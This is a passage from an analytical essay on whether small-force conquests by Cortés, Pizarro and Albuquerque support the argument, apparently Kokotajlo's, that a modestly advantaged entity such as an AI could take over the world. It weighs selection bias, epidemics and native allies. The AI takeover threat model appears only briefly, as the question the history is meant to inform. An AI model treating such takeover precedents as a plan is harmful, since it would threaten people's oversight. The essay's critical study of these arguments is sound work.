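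At 100 to 1, expeditions with an epidemic need A to be at least 1, and 97.7 per cent of them win. Half of those without an epidemic also win. This gives 195 wins with an epidemic and 400 without, so epidemics aided 33 per cent of the wins. At 10,000 to 1, an expedition without an epidemic needs an advantage at least four standard deviations above the average, which about 3 in 100,000 have. Expeditions with an epidemic need A to be at least 3, and 2.3 per cent of them win.

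| Force ratio, allies not counted | Chance of winning without an epidemic | Chance with an epidemic | Chance over all attempts | Share of wins that are epidemic-aided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 50% | 97.7% | 59.5% | 33% |
| 300 to 1 | 17% | 85% | 31% | 56% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 2.3% | 50% | 11.8% | 85% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 0.46% | 99% |

In every row, only 20 per cent of the attempts coincide with an epidemic, but almost all of the most lopsided wins are aided by one.

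The table also bears on the 90 per cent argument, according to which a factor of ten is too small to change the lesson. In the model, a factor of ten doubles the chance of winning at 100 to 1 and makes it 22 times as high at 1,000 to 1. When a task is near the limit of what attackers can do alone, moderate help accounts for most of their chance of success.

The steep rise in the last column depends on the shape of the curve for A. On a normal curve, very large advantages are so rare that an epidemic is almost the only way to win at extreme ratios. If A instead follows the long-tailed curve from the simulation of firms (a t-distribution with one degree of freedom), with the same centre and a scale of 0.5, the epidemic-aided share of wins is 30 per cent at 100 to 1, 46 per cent at 1,000 to 1 and 32 per cent at 10,000 to 1. The share falls at the highest ratio because many of those wins are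 by forces with enormous advantages of their own. It is therefore plausible that the most dramatic conquests are disproportionately epidemic-aided, but arithmetic can't prove this without a count of real conquests.

### Leaving out disease and choosing by drama

The 2020 dispute was mostly about whether Kokotajlo had left out an important cause. Omitting a cause is a different error from choosing cases for their drama, and a forecaster can make either without the other. The model gives the size of each error at 1,000 to 1.

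A forecaster who counted every attempt, including the failures, but didn't know about the epidemics would find a success rate of 11.8 per cent and credit it to weapons, tactics and allies. Expeditions that get no help from disease succeed 2.3 per cent of the time, so her figure would be about five times too high. She could correct it by finding out which expeditions met an epidemic.

Another forecaster accounts fully for the epidemics but collects only wins. The winners who had an epidemic have an average advantage of their own of 2.40, and those who had none average 3.19. The average for all winners is 2.52, or about 330 to 1, compared with 2, or 100 to 1, for all expeditions. He therefore thinks a typical expedition is more than three times as strong as it is. To correct this, he needs to include the expeditions that lost.

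Someone who makes both errors sees a win at 1,000 to 1 and concludes that the attackers' own advantage was at least 1,000 to 1, which is ten times the true average. Leaving out the losers raises the estimate from 100 to 330, and ignoring disease raises it from 330 to 1,000, so each error roughly triples it.

Dion (1998), in *Evidence and Inference in the Comparative Case Study*, notes that control variables cannot remove the bias from selecting on the outcome, and neither can more data, even an unlimited number of cases. Collier and Mahoney say that close study of the individual cases cannot remove it either. Such study can uncover causes that the researcher had missed, but it cannot make extreme cases typical.

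Reading Prescott's long history to find out how much smallpox mattered was the right way for Kokotajlo to address one of his two problems. But even if he had won the argument with Barnett outright, he would still have been generalizing from commanders he chose because they won. His critics make the same mistake if they take Cortés and Pizarro as proof that epidemics decide conquests, because they too have looked only at winners and do not know how often an epidemic struck and the invaders lost anyway.

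### Possible, likely and enough

Selection bias does more or less harm depending on what someone uses the conquests to show. They might use them to show that something is possible because it has happened at least once (an existence claim), how often attempts of a given kind succeed (a frequency claim), or how large an advantage is enough to overcome a given force ratio (a sufficiency claim).

Selecting on the outcome does no harm to an existence claim, because one genuine success proves it, however it was found. Dion explains the logic with necessary and sufficient conditions. To test whether revolutions happen only when a state is in crisis, a researcher can collect revolutions and check whether each had a crisis. Crises without revolutions are irrelevant to that claim. To test whether a crisis is enough to cause a revolution, the researcher has to collect crises and see what followed, because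 a list of revolutions cannot test that claim.

He shows the difference with a table of Latin American cases that Geddes made to test the sociologist Theda Skocpol's theory of revolution. In five cases, a country lost a war or territory and had no revolution in the next 20 years. Two revolutions, in Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979, happened without such a defeat beforehand, and one, in Bolivia in 1952, followed a defeat. The five cases refute the idea that defeat is enough for a revolution, but they have no bearing on whether it is necessary. Only Mexico and Nicaragua are evidence that it isn't necessary, and they might fit the theory if external threat were defined more broadly.

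Kokotajlo set out to refute the view that one entity can take over the world *only if* it outweighs everybody else combined. That view states a necessary condition, so by Dion's reasoning, successful takeovers are the right place to look for a counterexample, and the charge of cherry-picking does not apply to this part of Kokotajlo's argument. The cases may still not be counterexamples, since Cortés's coalition was about as large as the Aztec army by the final assault.

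Epidemics change what the cases prove. If smallpox helped a force win at 1,000 to 1, the win shows only that such a victory is possible with an epidemic. To show that it is possible without an epidemic, one needs a win in which disease didn't help. Kokotajlo's example is Afonso's capture of ports. Critics who hold that small forces overcome such odds only when disease helps them can also test their claim on a list of successes, since a single clear exception would refute it.

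A frequency claim needs a denominator, meaning all comparable attempts, including failures. A list of wins has a success rate of 100 per cent whatever the true rate is. In the model, the true rate at 1,000 to 1 is 11.8 per cent, which is an average of two very different rates, 50 per cent and 2.3 per cent. Collecting every attempt against long odds, won or lost, would avoid the problem, because it selects cases by difficulty and not by result. Kokotajlo's statement that small forces *occasionally* succeed is vague enough to avoid it too. His remark that the conquistadors' successes did not come amid a long string of failures is a frequency claim, and when a listener at his talk asked about failed conquistadors, he could offer only a rough guess. Anybody who raises a probability such as Carlsmith's 40 per cent because of the conquests also relies on a frequency claim.

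This selection does the most damage to claims that a given advantage is enough to win. In the model, at odds of 1,000 to 1, the winners who had an epidemic had advantages of their own worth about 250 to 1 on average. An observer who measures those advantages correctly but overlooks the epidemic will conclude that an advantage of 250 to 1 is enough to overcome odds of 1,000 to 1, though a force with that advantage and no epidemic always loses. Kokotajlo's lesson that having better technology and cunning, "but not that much better", can be enough is a claim of this kind. Testing it would mean collecting cases of forces with a modest edge and counting how many won.

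Some methodologists go further and reject studies of successes altogether. Collier and Mahoney quote the political scientists Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba, who wrote in 1994 that "nothing whatsoever can be learned" about the causes of an outcome without looking at cases where it was absent or different. Collier and Mahoney think this is too harsh, because close study of one or two successes can be the best way to start when people know little about a subject, and it can suggest explanations to test later. They also accept that a researcher may keep to a narrow set of cases, despite some bias, if causes seem to work differently elsewhere.

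That allowance has a condition, which Collier and Mahoney apply to the economist Michael Porter's study of ten successful trading nations. They would have excused the narrow choice if Porter had thought his findings applied only to those ten, but he said they held much more widely. Kokotajlo is in a similar position. He could defend a short list by saying that the Iberian conquests had causes specific to them, but then he could not use them as a guide to AI.

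### When each victory brings allies

In the model, a conquest is a single trial of strength, and an epidemic multiplies the attackers' power by ten. Kokotajlo gave up this kind of fixed multiplier in the discussion after his talk, when a commenter objected that conquests snowball.

The objection is right about the formula, but the selection effect does not depend on it and appears even without a multiplier. Suppose, again for illustration, that an army doubles with each victory and that one defeat destroys it. After ten victories it is 1,024 times its original size. With a 70 per cent chance of winning each battle, it wins all ten 2.8 per cent of the time. If an epidemic among its enemies raises that chance to 93 per cent, it wins all ten 48 per cent of the time. If one army in five gets the better odds, 81 per cent of the armies that win ten battles had an epidemic to help them, compared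 with 37 per cent of those that win three.

The objection is harder to answer if the battles get easier as the army grows. Suppose that after three victories an army has so many allies that nothing can stop it. Then 37 per cent of the successful armies had an epidemic, whether they went on to take a province or a continent, and choosing the largest conquests no longer favours those helped by epidemics. This weakens the selection argument, but it also weakens Kokotajlo's lesson about modest advantages, because a commander who takes a continent need not have had a greater advantage than one who takes a province. He only needed enough of an advantage to win three battles in a place where there was a continent to take. Denrell similarly describes his work with Liu as showing that extreme performance is a sign of strong rich-get-richer processes, not exceptional skill.

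Conquests probably snowball less than this extreme version requires. In the discussion after the talk, one participant doubted that conquest pays for itself within a generation, and asked why nobody has ever ruled the whole world if each conquest makes the next one easier. Kokotajlo replied that nobody has all the money either, although money helps people to make more. He added that distance, language and a loss of cohesion make large empires harder to run. Another participant estimated that big premodern empires levelled off at around 60 million people, and that the Mongol empire, which reached about 110 million, split up within a generation.

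Participants also gave two accounts of where a conqueror's allies come from. Replying to someone who doubted that conquest is worthwhile, Kokotajlo said that Cortés sent native armies against neighbouring states as soon as the Aztecs had fallen, so victory could quickly supply new soldiers. Someone else later pointed out that the peoples of Mexico were already hostile to one another and wanted help against the strongest local power. On that view, a newcomer to almost any divided region can find allies at the start of a war, with little help from earlier victories. Both could be true, with old rivalries supplying the first allies and victory supplying the later ones.

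If so, an outbreak's timing matters as well as its death toll. An epidemic that strikes while the invaders are still few and seeking allies can determine whether support for them starts to build at all, but one that arrives after most of the country has joined them changes much less.

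## What the Spanish won before and after the epidemics in Mexico and Peru

Smallpox reached Mexico about a year after Cortés did. By then he had won an alliance with Tlaxcala and taken the Aztec emperor hostage, but he had not yet recruited most of the army that would capture Tenochtitlan. Comparing what he achieved before and after the epidemic is therefore the best test of how much disease helped him. The role of disease in Peru is harder to judge, because every Spanish victory there came after the reported epidemic and historians disagree about what the disease was.

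### Mexico before smallpox

Cortés reached Tenochtitlan in November 1519. Partway through Prescott's history, Kokotajlo counted seven pitched battles that the 500 or so Spaniards had already won against forces 5 to 50 times larger. He still thought a single city-state could have destroyed them by attacking for several days without a break, and that they survived because Cortés was a skilful and lucky diplomat. The diplomacy mattered most in Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs that could have wiped out the expedition but joined it instead. The historian Robert McCaa writes in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (1994) that Maxixcatzin, a Tlaxcalan leader, was the first highland ruler to take Cortés's side.

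The battles, the alliance and the months in which the Spaniards governed through the captive emperor, Moctezuma, all came before smallpox. This is the strongest evidence on Kokotajlo's side of the dispute, because a few hundred men with steel, horses and diplomatic skill made these gains against an empire that the epidemic had not yet weakened.

In April 1520, a Spanish army under Pánfilo de Narváez landed near Veracruz to arrest Cortés. It was about twice the size of Cortés's force, but he beat it in a surprise attack and took the survivors into his army. Narváez's ships had also brought smallpox. Most Spanish chronicles blame an enslaved African man on board, while a judge who sailed with the fleet blamed Indians from Cuba. McCaa reports that all historians, including those who think the epidemic was mild, accept that it came with Narváez in April or May.

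Cortés's reinforcements and the virus thus arrived on the same ships, but the soldiers reached Tenochtitlan by the end of June, and smallpox did not get there until September or October. On the night of 30 June, which the Spaniards called the Noche Triste (the sad night), the Aztecs under Cuitlahuac, Moctezuma's successor, drove the Spaniards out of the city and nearly annihilated them and their Tlaxcalan allies.

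The Spaniards had steel, horses, cannon, Narváez's men and Tlaxcalan warriors when they were driven out of Tenochtitlan in June 1520, before smallpox reached the city. The defeat counts against the view that weapons and cunning were enough. It was an imperfect test, though, because Cortés was fighting from inside a hostile island city after his own men had provoked the revolt. He won in 1521 by besieging the city from outside with a huge native army, which might have worked against healthy defenders too.

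### What had changed by the siege

| | November 1519 | June 1520 | May 1521 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniards | about 500 | more than 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Steel and horses | yes | yes | yes |
| Smallpox in the capital | no | no | a two-month epidemic the previous autumn |
| Native allies | Tlaxcalans and others | Tlaxcalans and others | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors |
| Fleet built for a siege | no | no | yes |
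| Result | Cortés enters and takes the emperor hostage | the Aztecs drive him out | he takes the city after a siege |

Smallpox was only one difference between the defeat and the victory. When he won, Cortés also had a far larger native army, a fleet on the lake and a position outside the city. To credit disease with the victory, one must show that it helped bring about these other changes or weakened the defenders enough to matter by itself.

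The alliance with Tlaxcala probably survived without help from disease. After the Noche Triste the Aztecs tried to rally all the native kingdoms against the invaders, but Maxixcatzin persuaded the Tlaxcalans to stay with Cortés. McCaa notes that Maxixcatzin later died of smallpox but, "fortunately for Cortés," only after the Tlaxcalans had decided. The date of his death is unknown. Smallpox was already moving inland during those weeks, but nobody on record gave it as a reason for staying loyal.

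The epidemic in Tenochtitlan began around the end of September and lasted sixty days. Nahua elders, speakers of the Aztecs' language, described it some decades later to the Franciscan friar Bernardino de Sahagún. People lay covered in pustules and could not turn over, and many starved because nobody was well enough to feed them. The elders said it greatly weakened the Aztec warriors. Cuitlahuac died of it in late November or early December, after ruling for eighty days. Cortés was back in the valley in January.

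Cuitlahuac's death weakened the Aztecs politically. A new Aztec ruler normally secured the loyalty of subject towns by raiding them, but his young successor, Cuauhtémoc, had no chance to do that before Cortés began winning the towns over one at a time, often by negotiation. McCaa quotes a military history he considers authoritative, which calls the Spanish victory "more political than military" and attributes it to the deaths of two kings and to the tens of thousands of native troops who joined Cortés. Smallpox killed Cuitlahuac, and the other king died after the Spaniards had taken him prisoner.

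Disease also gave Cortés a say in who ruled his allies' towns. He told the Spanish king that many chieftains were dying of smallpox and that their people wanted him to name the successors. He had a motive for writing this, since he needed to justify appointing rulers without royal permission. But Bernal Díaz, a soldier in his army who was in Tlaxcala when Cortés was making such appointments, also described them. Kokotajlo looked in Prescott for evidence that disease helped the Spaniards keep control and mostly did not find it. The letter and Díaz's account are evidence of this kind.

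Two of Cortés's soldiers thought that the epidemic had made the fighting easier. Díaz wrote that the Spanish entered Texcoco, a city near the capital, without opposition in January 1521, partly because many warriors were still too weak to fight. Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia testified in the 1540s that more than a quarter of the native people had died and that this had hastened the end of the war by removing warriors and captains "against whom we would have had to fight". He was asking the crown to reward him for his part in the siege, so he had no reason to exaggerate how much smallpox had helped.

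The friar Toribio de Motolinía, who arrived in 1524, wrote that smallpox had mostly killed the poor and children, whereas the siege had killed the lords and leaders. If he was right, the epidemic did less harm to the Aztec command than the list of dead rulers suggests. Native annals were partly meant to record the deaths of rulers, and they seldom mention anyone else. Both accounts could be right, because a disease that kills mostly children can still kill a king, and the loss of one king at the end of 1520 mattered a great deal.

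### How bad was the epidemic of 1520?

Historians who make disease central have been widely followed outside their field. One friar claimed that more than half the people died in most provinces. Alfred Crosby wrote in 1967 that this might be exaggerated, "but perhaps not as much as we might think". Jared Diamond brought the argument to a much wider public. PBS's *Guns Germs & Steel*, the television companion to his book, describes the native peoples as effectively doomed once the germs arrived. Medical reviews often go further than historians. *Emergence of epidemic diseases* calls smallpox the "pivotal factor" in the Aztec defeat, and *Microorganisms as Shapers of Human Civilization, from Pandemics to Even Our Genomes* presents the view that smallpox did more than any Spanish military strategy to bring down Tenochtitlan.

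The first of these reviews also places the outbreak during the siege, but the Nahua elders said that it began before the Spaniards reappeared and ended after sixty days, about five months before the siege started. By the time Cortés attacked, the people of the city had survived the epidemic. They were probably short of food and workers, but they still held out until August.

In 1993, Francis Brooks argued instead that the epidemic was, as McCaa quotes him, "a mild attack of smallpox, such as occurred in contemporary Europe", with some deaths and little further effect. He argued that the stories of mass death all derive from Motolinía, who compared Mexico's sufferings to the ten plagues of Egypt, and that later writers copied him. He also denied that the sources attribute Cuitlahuac's death to smallpox.

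McCaa began with some sympathy for this argument and then checked Brooks's sources. The judge who sailed with Narváez reported in August 1520, nearly four years before Motolinía reached Mexico, that smallpox had done great harm on the mainland. Peter Martyr, a chronicler in Spain who died in 1526, recorded that Cuitlahuac had died of smallpox, and so did the native Annals of Tenochtitlan. The annals of another town, Tecamachalco, have only one entry for 1520, a "very frightful great smallpox", and do not mention the Spanish conquest. McCaa also traced the largest estimate to an abridgment of Motolinía's work. Motolinía had written that half the people died in some provinces and a little fewer in others, and a later abridger changed this to more than half in most provinces.

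McCaa argues convincingly that a deadly epidemic happened and that it killed Cuitlahuac. He also gives a good reason to think it was much worse than a European outbreak. Nearly every Spaniard caught smallpox in childhood, so epidemics in Europe killed mainly children. In Mexico the disease struck every age at once. If children made up a third of the population, he reasons, the death rate would have been three times Europe's, even before counting the people who died because nobody could nurse them. But he concedes that nobody can say whether a tenth or half of the people died.

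| What the figure covers | Share of people lost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Central Mexico, epidemic of 1520 | between 10% and 50%, perhaps near the middle | McCaa |
| All native people, epidemic of 1520 | more than 25% | Vázquez de Tapia, a participant |
| Central Mexico, whole sixteenth century | more than 50%, probably more than 75%, and over 90% in some lowlands | McCaa |

Other modern estimates for 1520 fall in the same range. *Demographic catastrophe and its causes*, an outline for a talk, puts deaths at between a fifth and a half of the population of Mexico City, and *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*, another medical review, puts them at between a fifth and a third for Mexico within six months. The 90 per cent figure common in popular accounts also covers later generations. The epidemics of 1545 and 1576 were each probably deadlier than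 the one in 1520, and Sahagún claimed to have buried 10,000 people in a single district during the 1545 epidemic. The Spaniards also reduced the population through forced labour, enslavement and ruinous taxes.

Deaths in 1520 therefore cut the population of central Mexico by half at most, not by the 90 per cent in Kokotajlo's argument. If the epidemic helped Cortés more than those deaths alone would have, the additional help came from the death of a king, the confusion over who should rule, and the weakness of the survivors.

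Historians also disagree about why so many people died. The historian David Jones objects that saying American Indians had "no immunity" mixes up several possibilities. They may have lacked protective genes or the antibodies that Europeans acquired in childhood, or the hunger, exhaustion and stress of colonial rule may have weakened their immune systems. Deaths that colonial rule made more likely are a consequence of conquest and cannot help to explain it. Colonial conditions may account for many of the later deaths, but not for those in Tenochtitlan in 1520, when no living Spaniards remained in the city.

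### Counting the allies

Smallpox largely spared the Spaniards, but by 1521 they made up only about 1% of their army. Kokotajlo's figures for the final assault give 80 to 300 defenders for each Spaniard, but only 0.4 to 3.7 for each attacker when the allies are included, so the attackers may have outnumbered the defenders.

Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* rejects as a myth the story that Cortés and 500 Spaniards overthrew the Aztec empire. A 2021 post on Oxford University Press's blog follows Restall and adds that the story has produced a second myth, that the Tlaxcalans betrayed their own people. The Tlaxcalans and the Aztecs were not one people, since they had been at war long before the Spaniards came. On this account, Tlaxcala was fighting its own war, with Cortés as a useful partner.

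Smallpox also killed the Spaniards' native allies. Diego Muñoz Camargo, a chronicler of Tlaxcala, thought the epidemic of 1520 was probably the worst of the three great epidemics in his province, because the province had the most people then. The allies' deaths cancel much of the advantage the Spanish seem to gain from the disease when only Aztecs and Spaniards are counted. Suppose 200,000 Aztec warriors faced 100,000 allies and 1,000 Spaniards after smallpox had killed a quarter of the native warriors on each side. The ratio of Aztecs to Spaniards alone would be 267 to one before the epidemic and 200 to one after it. With allies included, the ratio would be about two to one both times.

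The epidemic could have shifted the balance of forces by killing a larger share of the Aztecs than of Cortés's allies. Even if it killed half of the Aztec warriors and only a tenth of the allied ones, the two extremes of McCaa's range, the ratio of Aztecs to Spaniards and allies would have fallen by a factor of 1.8. There is some reason to think that the allies died at a lower rate, because Cortés's men knew how to nurse smallpox and the Aztecs had nobody to teach them. McCaa cites an epidemic among the Hopi of Arizona in 1898 and 1899, in which 24 of 421 infected people who accepted nursing died, or 6 per cent, compared with 74 per cent in a settlement that refused it. But McCaa says that nobody knows whether the Spaniards nursed the Tlaxcalans, and Muñoz Camargo's account gives no sign that the epidemic was mild in Tlaxcala.

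Counting the allies therefore weakens both sides' arguments in the 2020 dispute. Barnett has to explain how smallpox could decide a war between two native armies that both caught it. Kokotajlo can no longer present the siege as a victory over enormous odds, because Cortés's side had enough people to win. It is still remarkable that 500 foreigners came to lead such a coalition and rule the country after it won. The timing suggests that Cortés's weapons and diplomacy got him into the coalition, and that smallpox then helped him expand it and choose some of its leaders.

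Disease may have mattered more after the victory than before it. The epidemics of 1545 and 1576 struck former allies and former enemies alike, while the Spaniards kept receiving settlers from Europe. If Tlaxcala had kept its population, it would have been better able to resist any Spanish attempt to rule it. The Spaniards' advantage could have been quite small during the siege and become very large over the following sixty years.

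### Peru: an epidemic without a diagnosis

In the usual account, which Barnett took from Diamond, smallpox killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, causing the civil war that Atahualpa had just won when Pizarro arrived. In November 1532, Pizarro's 168 men ambushed and captured Atahualpa at the town of Cajamarca. They executed him the next year.

Modern accounts disagree on when the Inca emperor Huayna Capac died. Diamond puts his death around 1526, CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA*, a news report from an infectious disease centre, gives 1527, and PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas* gives the spring of 1528. The cause is even less certain. *Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez, 2004) calls the documentary evidence for smallpox in the region before 1558 "both thin and contradictory". A broad range of sources describes the 1520 outbreak in Mexico, but the case for smallpox in Peru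 depends almost entirely on brief remarks in chronicles, few of which clearly say that Huayna Capac died of it.

The chroniclers who describe the emperor's illness disagree. Several name smallpox, but Garcilaso de la Vega wrote that he fell ill with chills after bathing in a lake and then had a fever for days. A fever with a severe rash would also fit bartonellosis, a bacterial infection that sandflies spread in the Andes and that has broken out among armies and labour gangs. The Spaniards did not know the disease and could easily have mistaken it for smallpox.

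Other scholars have treated the spread of smallpox to the Andes ahead of Pizarro as settled. *Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples* (1993), a British Academy paper, cites it as a well-documented case. In July 2026, researchers published the first direct proof that the virus reached the region in the colonial period, smallpox DNA from two of thirteen people buried at a site in northern Chile. Live Science's *500-year-old Inca mummies prove that European colonists brought devastating smallpox* dates the two virus genomes to between 1492 and 1631. That range runs from 40 years before Cajamarca to 99 years after it, so the genomes do not establish whether smallpox arrived before Pizarro.

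No one has a good figure for how many people in Peru had died by 1532. R. Alan Covey, an archaeologist, told CIDRAP that census data from the 1570s show the population falling by about half in about 30 years, but those years came after the conquest. *Microorganisms as Shapers of Human Civilization* gives about 10 million people in 1532 and 8.3 million around 1550, a 17 per cent decline that also starts with Pizarro's arrival. Khrystyne Tschinkel, a bioarchaeologist, told CIDRAP that it is odd to have so many deaths and almost no record of them apart from what colonists wrote.

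The overall death toll from epidemics matters less in explaining Pizarro's campaign than in explaining the conquest of Mexico. At Cajamarca, Pizarro captured Atahualpa in an ambush rather than defeating a weakened army in the field. Atahualpa had come with unarmed attendants because he did not expect 168 foreigners to attack. The epidemic helped Pizarro mainly by killing Huayna Capac and his heir, which led to a civil war that left discontented nobles and provinces for him to recruit from. Their deaths from any other cause could have started the same war.

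If smallpox killed them, Pizarro benefited from a disease that his own countrymen had brought to the continent, even if he did not know it. If a local infection killed them, he was lucky to arrive when he did, and the Spaniards' immunity played no part. Either way, someone who picks the conquest of Peru for its drama has picked an unusually lucky case, though it is a case of disease advantage only if smallpox was the cause.

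Local allies were also important in Peru. When Manco Inca besieged the Spaniards in Cuzco in 1536, fewer than 1,000 Andeans fought on their side at first. The number grew to more than 4,000 as two of Manco's brothers and other nobles changed sides. Restall thinks Pizarro's forces would probably have perished without these allies. The Inca elite remained divided for several years after the civil war.

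### Was the outcome overdetermined?

An outcome is overdetermined when it has several causes, each enough to produce it. The military historian Bret Devereaux, whom a reader quoted to Kokotajlo, applies the idea to the Americas in *Teaching Paradox, Europa Universalis IV, Part IV* (2021), an essay on his blog ACOUP about a computer game. He lists germs, steel, horses, ocean-going ships, and dense, disciplined formations of soldiers, and argues that any one of these would probably have been enough by itself.

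Most of the advantages on his list were old, and he thinks a Roman legion or a Han Chinese army from fifteen centuries earlier would have had many of them if it could have crossed the ocean. He cites a 1991 essay by John Guilmartin on the fall of the Inca empire and an essay by Wayne Lee on North America to support the point that the decisive technologies were often pikes, horses and metal axes, not guns.

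If Devereaux is right that steel or horses would have been enough without disease, Barnett's claim that the Spaniards needed disease is false. But Devereaux also puts the Spaniards' military technology thousands of years ahead, which weakens Kokotajlo's lesson about modest advantages. The most direct objection to the selection argument therefore includes a premise that makes the conquests less useful to the people that argument is aimed at.

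Kokotajlo explained to a critic that he had meant advantages on paper. Judged by results, he said, Spanish technology was obviously far superior, but both armies were mostly men on foot with shields and bows, and an observer comparing them beforehand would have underestimated the difference. He expected people to underrate an AI's better drones and rockets in the same way. This is a reasonable warning to forecasters that a large advantage can look small in advance, but it is not evidence that a small advantage is enough.

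The timing in Mexico also counts against part of Devereaux's claim. In June 1520 the Spaniards had steel, horses, disciplined soldiers and reinforcements brought by ship, yet they nearly lost everything. The claim holds up better for whole societies than for single expeditions. Spain could have kept sending armies if Cortés had died, so an eventual Spanish conquest may have been very likely even if his own chances were poor. Devereaux says that whichever Old World society first landed an army in the Americas was "very likely to conquer it", and he sets no limit on how long that might take or how many men it might need. Kokotajlo needs something more specific, a small force that wins quickly with little help from home.

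Devereaux makes this point briefly at the start of a long essay on why Europe overtook Asia, and he leaves the evidence to Guilmartin and Lee. He also says that historians who argue in print for a single cause usually accept a blend of causes in conversation, but he was talking about the rise of Europe, not the fall of the Aztecs.

### Why two cases cannot separate germs from steel and horses

Cortés and Pizarro both brought steel and horses to places where, on the usual account, Old World diseases had arrived or were about to. A historian can show how steel, horses and disease each helped the Spanish, but finding out how much each one helped requires comparing a campaign that had it with one that did not.

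The model in the previous section measured advantages in powers of ten. Suppose that germs, steel and horses contributed the amounts g, s and h, and that the Spaniards needed a combined advantage of 3 to overcome odds of 1,000 to one. Their victory shows only that

g + s + h ≥ 3.

If g is 2 and the others are 0.5 each, germs contributed the most, multiplying the Spaniards' strength by 100 while steel and horses each multiplied it by about 3. If g is 0.3 and the others are 1.35 each, germs only doubled their strength. Both sets of numbers add up to 3, so both are consistent with the victory. More victories with the same three ingredients would give the same inequality again. Statisticians call causes like these collinear, meaning that they vary together so closely that their separate effects cannot be estimated from the data.

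The two conquests are also not independent. Pizarro copied Cortés and, by Prescott's account, talked to him before setting out. Both men came from Spain with similar weapons, captured the ruler and recruited his enemies. Counting the conquests as two separate trials exaggerates how much evidence they provide.

Adding up each cause's contribution is a simplification, because the causes may have interacted. Horses and steel made Cortés worth joining, and smallpox then killed rulers who might have kept their towns from joining him. If he needed both to win, no particular percentage of the victory can be attributed to smallpox.

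The causes can be partly separated in Mexico because Cortés had steel and horses in the months before September 1520, when smallpox had not yet reached the capital. His remarkable run of successes in those months shows that disease did not do everything, and his one disaster makes it hard to believe that disease did nothing. In Peru, separating the causes depends on whether smallpox had arrived by the time Huayna Capac died. If it had not, the Spanish used steel, horses and diplomacy to conquer an empire that had just fought a civil war, and Peru is a much better precedent for Kokotajlo's argument than it is now. If it had, Peru remains a case in which the attackers had every advantage at once.

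## Small-force conquests where attackers had no disease advantage

Campaigns in India, the Persian Gulf and the Malay Peninsula are a better test than Mexico and Peru of what a small force can do without help from disease, because Europeans and Asians had long shared most of the same infections. If small forces won as much and as fast there, the selection argument would be much weaker. Kokotajlo thought Afonso de Albuquerque's victories showed that they did.

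### Afonso at Hormuz, Goa and Malacca

Much of the detail about Afonso's campaigns comes from the *Commentaries* that his son compiled, which may exaggerate the size of the armies Afonso faced. Stephens's *Rulers of India*, an old biography of Afonso, follows the *Commentaries* closely.

Hormuz, an island city at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, controlled much of the trade between India and Persia. Afonso reached it in October 1507 with six ships. The king agreed to become a vassal of Portugal and pay tribute, and Afonso began to build a fortress. His captains wanted to collect cargoes in India instead, and five of them signed a letter refusing to land or fight. Four sailors deserted to the king's chief minister and told him about the quarrel. Afonso beat the troops who opposed his landing, but the minister held out. In April 1508 the Portuguese left with the fortress unfinished, and four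 of the captains then abandoned Afonso.

Afonso returned to Hormuz in 1515 with 26 ships, as governor of Portuguese India. This time the king handed over the fortress after negotiations. Afonso had the king's favourite adviser murdered in front of him, then persuaded the king to give up his artillery and disarm the inhabitants. Disunity among the conquerors had delayed Afonso at Hormuz by seven years, though Kokotajlo counts it among the handicaps that they overcame.

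Goa belonged to the sultanate of Bijapur, whose ruler, Yusuf Adil Shah, had doubled the taxes on his Hindu subjects. Timoja, a Hindu captain with his own galleys, urged Afonso to attack while Yusuf was away. *The Portuguese Commander Albuquerque’s Entrance into Goa and Description of Malabar*, a translated extract from the *Commentaries*, describes about 1,000 Portuguese and 200 men of Malabar entering the city without resistance in March 1510. Hindus in the surrounding country then rose against the sultan's garrisons.

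Yusuf returned with 60,000 men, and by the end of May he had driven the Portuguese out to their ships. Bad weather trapped them in the harbour until August, short of food and losing men to desertion. After they escaped, Afonso gathered reinforcements, and Stephens counts fourteen ships and 1,500 soldiers that arrived from Portugal during the year. In November Afonso attacked again with 1,700 Portuguese, Timoja's men and troops from a neighbouring Hindu ruler. Yusuf had taken his main army far inland and left a garrison of about 4,000. The Portuguese stormed the city in a day, killing half the garrison and losing 40 men. Afonso then ordered the city's Muslim population killed.

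Afonso therefore lost Goa when he faced 60 enemies for each Portuguese soldier, and took it when he faced little more than two. Yusuf died ten days after the second attack, leaving a boy as his heir. Even so, Bijapur's armies returned while Afonso was in Malacca and nearly starved the city into surrender. The Portuguese did not secure Goa until late 1512, after fourteen more ships had arrived from Portugal and 1,700 Portuguese had besieged 6,000 soldiers in a nearby castle.

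Malacca, on the strait between India and China, was Afonso's most impressive victory. Chinese merchants told the Portuguese that the sultan had about 20,000 fighting men. He also had thousands of guns. Estimates of Afonso's force run from 700 Portuguese with 300 Indian auxiliaries to 1,500 Portuguese with 800 Indian and Chinese allies. The sultan's men therefore outnumbered the Portuguese by between 13 and 29 to one, or by between 9 and 20 to one counting Afonso's allies. Afonso attacked a key bridge on 25 July 1511, withdrew when his men tired, and took the city for good in August. By one count he lost 28 men.

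Malacca's guns mattered less than their number suggests. Rui de Araújo, a Portuguese trade agent held prisoner by the sultan, reported that the city lacked gunpowder and trained gunners. It had wooden stockades instead of walls. Its chief minister had recently been assassinated, and its foreign merchants felt little loyalty to the sultan. A Hindu merchant had helped the prisoners smuggle out letters. After the city fell, a Javanese leader, whom Afonso later had executed for plotting, supplied 600 soldiers to chase the sultan inland.

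Kokotajlo writes that plague and civil war played no part in these victories. He is right about plague, and none of Afonso's enemies was in a civil war like Peru's. But Afonso took Goa with the help of local rebels while its sultan was away, and Malacca's elite was divided. Feuds between rival Muslim empires also made it harder for Egypt, the Ottomans and Persia to act together against Portugal. These kinds of disorder were ordinary, which supports Kokotajlo's view that conquerors can often find some. But their presence also suggests that he should have kept his caveat about "times of chaos & disruption" instead of withdrawing it.

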